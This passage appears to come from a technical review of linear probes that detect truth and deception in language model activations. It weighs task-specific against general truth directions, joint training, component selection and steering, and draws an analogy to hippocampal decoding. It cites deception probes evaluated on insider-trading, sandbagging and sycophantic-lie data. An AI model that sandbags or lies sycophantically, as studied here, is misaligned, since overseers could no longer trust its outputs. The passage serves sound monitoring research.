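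Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should build specialised probes for particular threats instead of looking for a universal detector. This is sensible advice about transfer, but it does not settle the question of representation, because they trained each probe on a single pair of instructions and never on several kinds of deception together.

### The case for task-specific truth

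In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) draw a conclusion about the model itself from failed transfer. They had three language models answer questions from seven datasets: four of general knowledge, one of biology and two of mathematics. Another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The team then trained a linear probe on each dataset to predict correctness from the activations at the end of the answer, and tested each probe on the other six datasets.

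Probes transferred between three of the general-knowledge datasets, but mostly failed to transfer between general knowledge, biology and mathematics. The cosine between two probes' weights was usually below 0.5. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The team also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero without harming performance. Sparse probes for different tasks usually shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights. Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models probably have several "irreconcilable" geometries of truth, which depend on the task.

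The geometric evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.59 means the cosine explains 35% of the variation in transfer, and the 42 pairs are not independent because they come from only seven probes. An ordinary cosine can also be close to −1 even when two probes rank the test data almost identically, as the earlier comparison showed. Similarly, sparse probes with no weights in common can detect the same thing, because the sparsity penalty may keep either of two activations that carry the same information.

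Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs of truth probes, including a pair with a transfer AUC of 0.99, and that it explained only 56% of the variation in transfer scores. The Mahalanobis cosine explained much more, but it is a correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so a low value is mostly another measure of the failure to transfer.

### The reply from joint training and erasure

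Ying and colleagues argue that a probe may fail to transfer because training missed a general direction that does exist. They propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from general ones that work in every domain to specific ones that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain may combine both kinds, so its success or failure elsewhere depends on the mixture.

Their main evidence is a single probe trained on all the domains together. On held-out examples, it did about as well as the best probe for each domain, including the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

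To find more such directions, they then trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate across the domains, and the next four also did well. After erasing these directions and others shared by several domains, they trained a separate probe on each domain. Most of these probes still did well on their own domain but were near chance on the others.

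In another experiment, researchers erased the information about one type of truth, such as fictional truth, and retrained probes on the remaining types. The probes still scored perfectly on the type they were trained on, but their transfer to other types sometimes collapsed. Erasing one type could break the transfer between two others, which suggests that all three had shared some directions.

A mathematical model fitted to these results attributed most of the shared information to directions common to three to six domains, not to a single direction common to all. This is only an indirect estimate, because the fitting procedure favours solutions with few directions. It still suggests that tasks have overlapping representations of truth, rather than one universal representation or a separate one for each task.

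### Does joint training find something shared?

A joint probe can succeed even if the domains have nothing in common. Suppose there are ten domains, each with its own truth feature. In its own domain, a feature has a gap of 9 between true and false statements. In the other nine it is pure noise, and its standard deviation is 1 everywhere. A probe that adds all ten features has a gap of 9 and a standard deviation of √10 in every domain, so

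AUC = Φ(9 / (√10 × √2)) ≈ 0.98

This probe is ten specific probes added together, although it looks general. In an eleventh domain with its own truth feature, all ten of the probe's features are noise and its AUC is 0.5. A probe that had found one feature shared by all eleven domains would keep its high AUC there.

Testing on new examples from the training domains rules out memorised examples, but it can't distinguish these two cases because both kinds of probe pass. The two studies agree on the basic observation. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their datasets, it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. Adding up the weights of the seven specialised probes worked about equally well, as expected if the joint probe were a sum of separate parts. Azizian and colleagues interpreted their result as evidence of separate truths, while Ying and colleagues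 interpreted theirs as evidence of a general one.

The expectation-inverted statements make a simple shared direction even less likely. Their labels are the opposite of literal truth, so a direction that tracks literal truth can't do well on both them and the ordinary statements. The joint probe must use something else, such as a representation of whether a statement violates the user's expectations, which would be a different kind of abstraction, or separate features for the two situations.

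Testing the joint probe on a domain left out of its training would help to decide. Ying and colleagues tested theirs only on domains it had trained on. Without a held-out domain, it is hard to refute the reply that training missed the general direction, because someone can always propose a better probe. With one, the reply can be tested, because a probe that found the general direction should also work on the held-out domain.

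Three other studies have run this test, with mixed results:

- Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. Performance dropped substantially for every choice of held-out dataset. A non-linear probe, which could send different inputs to different sub-probes, did no better.
- *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on more than 40 datasets. On tasks left out of training, one kind of probe beat both baselines on seven of eight datasets.
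- Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used five datasets of questions and factual claims. Probes trained on one dataset had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the others. Training on all but the test dataset raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters, but hardly helped the older and smaller GPT-2 models.

The results may disagree partly because the probes had to detect different things. Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of text a model reads from the correctness of an answer it writes. Cho and colleagues gave their models correct and incorrect answers to read, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the models had written. If a model writes a wrong answer because it has learned a falsehood, it may represent that answer as true, and the output of a perfect truth probe would then not match the label. To predict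 such labels, a probe may have to detect signs of difficulty, which could well differ between biology and arithmetic.

Azizian and colleagues also tested tasks that were farther apart, since none of Cho and colleagues' five datasets consists of mathematics problems. The positive results are therefore evidence for a representation that covers many kinds of factual question, but it remains doubtful that this representation extends to reasoning.

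### Choosing which directions to keep

If a probe fails because it mixes general and specific directions, removing the specific ones should help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this with the roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging data described earlier. The researchers kept the first 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the roleplaying data and trained probes on different subsets of these components. They fit every probe's weights on the roleplaying data, except for those of a reference probe, which they trained on the target data.

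| Probe | Target labels used for | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roleplaying probe | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components that a language model rated as general | Nothing | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen by a greedy search | Choosing components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained reference | Setting the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The greedy search added one component at a time, picking the one that most improved the AUC on labelled target data. It stopped after about 15 components, yet its probe came close to the reference. The language model chose components using only roleplaying examples, and its choice closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the greedy probe. Keeping the components that the ordinary probe weighted most brought no improvement, so the directions that probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred.

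A search with target labels can produce a result similar to the greedy one without any shared concept, so the greedy result is not enough to conclude that the roleplaying data contained a transferable direction. Suppose each of the 100 components separates the target classes by half a standard deviation, with a sign unrelated to its sign in the roleplaying data. About 50 components will have the same sign in both datasets by chance. A probe that gives equal weight to 14 of these has an SNR of 0.5 × √14, or 1.87, and an AUC of 0.91. Cross-validation does not remove this effect, because these chance matches hold in every part of the target data.

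The probe built from the language model's ratings is better evidence, since no target labels influenced it. Its gain on insider trading is large, though it comes from one model and one training set. The researchers did not remove the selected components while the model was running, so their results concern what the model represents and don't show whether it uses those representations.

### Does the model use the general direction?

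Ying and colleagues tested use by steering. They took 1,024 factual questions and paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a truth direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced the ratio by about 7%. The domain-specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

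Both effects are small. The questions also favour the specific directions, many of which came from factual statements, while the general direction had to fit sycophantic lies as well. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. A fairer comparison would include random directions, as Shi's test did, and would also steer the model on questions where sycophancy is the problem. For now, the experiment suggests that a direction can be good for monitoring a model even if the model doesn't rely on it to answer.

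Cho and colleagues got a larger effect. Steering Qwen2-7B along a correctness direction shifted its rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. They learned this direction from a single dataset, so the result fits the finding that specific directions steer better. When they erased the directions that carried the correctness signal, their probes fell to chance. This shows that the probes depend on those directions. They describe the directions as necessary, but only a change in the model's answers would show that the model depends on them too.

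### Two readings of a reversed score

Some researchers go further and treat a reversal as evidence for a shared representation. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, 21 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes played a game where they chased prey across a screen with a joystick. Many rounds had two prey, and the researchers called the one the player eventually caught "chosen". They trained a linear decoder on hippocampal neuron activity to tell whether the player's avatar was on the left or right of the screen, then applied it to the positions of the prey.

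| Decoder trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Own avatar | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Own avatar | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

These are accuracies, not AUCs, but chance is still 0.5 because left and right were equally common. The researchers interpret 0.32 as a shared code with an inverted axis. They see the maps for the player and the unchosen prey as reversed, "much like photographic negatives", and argue that the decoder still generalises if the reversal is taken into account.

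A reversed shortcut could give the same number. Suppose the neurons encode only the avatar's position, and the avatar and the unchosen prey are on opposite sides of the screen 68% of the time. A perfect decoder of the avatar's position would then have an accuracy of 0.32 for the unchosen prey. The game could easily create this pattern, because the two prey start in different places and the player follows one of them. A weaker tendency to be on opposite sides might be enough to give 0.32, since the researchers averaged the neurons' activity over many moments when the prey was in the same place.

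Other results in the study leave both readings open. In a single-neuron model that accounts for correlated positions, 19% of the neurons tracked the unchosen prey, so the hippocampus probably does represent it. But the decoding procedure doesn't correct for those correlations. The average similarity between the neurons' maps for the avatar and the unchosen prey was 0.04, on a scale where −1 means opposite and 0 means unrelated. The maps don't look like opposites overall, though the average could hide a reversal limited to left and right.

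### Tests that separate the readings

The most direct test is to vary the label while holding the suspected shortcut fixed. In the hippocampal data, this means using only moments when the avatar is on the left and checking whether the decoder's score depends on the side of the unchosen prey. Accuracy stays below 0.5 if the neurons encode that prey on a reversed axis, but returns to 0.5 if the reversal came only from the avatar's position.

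Crossing has to involve the shortcut itself, as a study of factual errors illustrates. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for why correctness probes fail to transfer: shortcuts in the labels, probes that are too simple, and the absence of a general representation. To remove shortcuts, they added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained a small neural network to detect whether the word was right. They paired both correct and incorrect answers with each word equally often, so a feature of the answer alone, such as its length, could not predict the label.

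Probes for three small language models were trained on one collection of trivia questions and tested on two others. On those two, the new probes had AUCs of 0.57 to 0.74 and beat conventional probes in five of six cases. On the original collection, the conventional probes were better for two of the three models. This would be expected if conventional probes learn shortcuts that don't transfer to other collections. The new probes' significant transfer is evidence for a representation that covers all three collections.

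However, the design does not fully exclude shortcuts. If short answers are more often correct, a non-linear probe can combine answer length with the word that follows, and learn to associate "True" with short answers and "False" with long ones, as Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge. Balancing length between correct and incorrect answers would remove this shortcut. The conventional probes also read the activations at a different position, so the labels may not be the only reason for the difference.

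Another test is to remove the shortcut from the training data and train again. If the reversal disappears, the shortcut probably caused it, as with the lie probe trained on answers in which truth and compliance conflicted. If it persists, either the axis is truly reversed or another shortcut remains. Erasing the shortcut's direction from the activations is quicker but riskier, because it can also remove part of the concept.

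A target-trained reference cannot separate the two readings on uncrossed data. A decoder trained on the unchosen prey could do well under either reading by learning that activity for "avatar on the right" means "prey on the left". The reference is informative on crossed data, where a score at chance would mean that no linear rule could find the prey's position. Training on both conditions together also helps. In the two-feature example, training on the first and last rows together cancels the shortcut and recovers the concept, with an AUC of 0.760 on both. But if the only information the conditions share lies on an axis that reverses, no fixed direction along that axis can work in both.

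Testing on several far sets can show whether the score depends on how strongly, and in which direction, the shortcut is linked to the label, as it does for the classifier that uses only colour. The hippocampal recordings already allow a version of this test. For each decoder, the researchers could calculate how often the unchosen prey was on the opposite side from the avatar, the chosen prey or the player's gaze. If these frequencies predict the accuracies of 0.32, 0.26 and 0.44, correlated positions are the simpler explanation.
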